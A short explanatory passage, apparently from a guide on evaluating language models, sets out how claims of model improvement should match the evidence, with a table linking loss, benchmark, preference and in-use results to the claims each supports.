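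### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer who has results for each group can publish them along with the rule behind the headline. In the two-group example, an accurate announcement would be that the larger model is better for group A, worse for group B and better on an equal average. Readers who care most about the worst-off group could then reject the verdict without disputing the data. With less evidence, the developer has to make a narrower claim:

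| Evidence | Claim it supports | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss | The model predicts this kind of text better | To claim greater ability: results on tasks, using the finished model |
| Higher benchmark accuracy | The model gets more of these tasks right under this scoring rule | To claim better output: judgements by people who do such work and can check the answers, on material the model has not trained on |
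| Higher average preference | These voters choose its answers more often, for the requests they made | To claim that it is better for every group: separate results for each, with enough votes and the same requests |
| Higher preference in each group tested | Members of these groups prefer its answers | To claim that it helps them: a trial of what they achieve. If the groups disagree, an overall verdict also needs a stated rule for combining them |
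| Better results in use | These people did this task better or faster than with the alternative tested | To credit scale: models that differ only in scale. To include other people or tasks: further trials, with results for each group |
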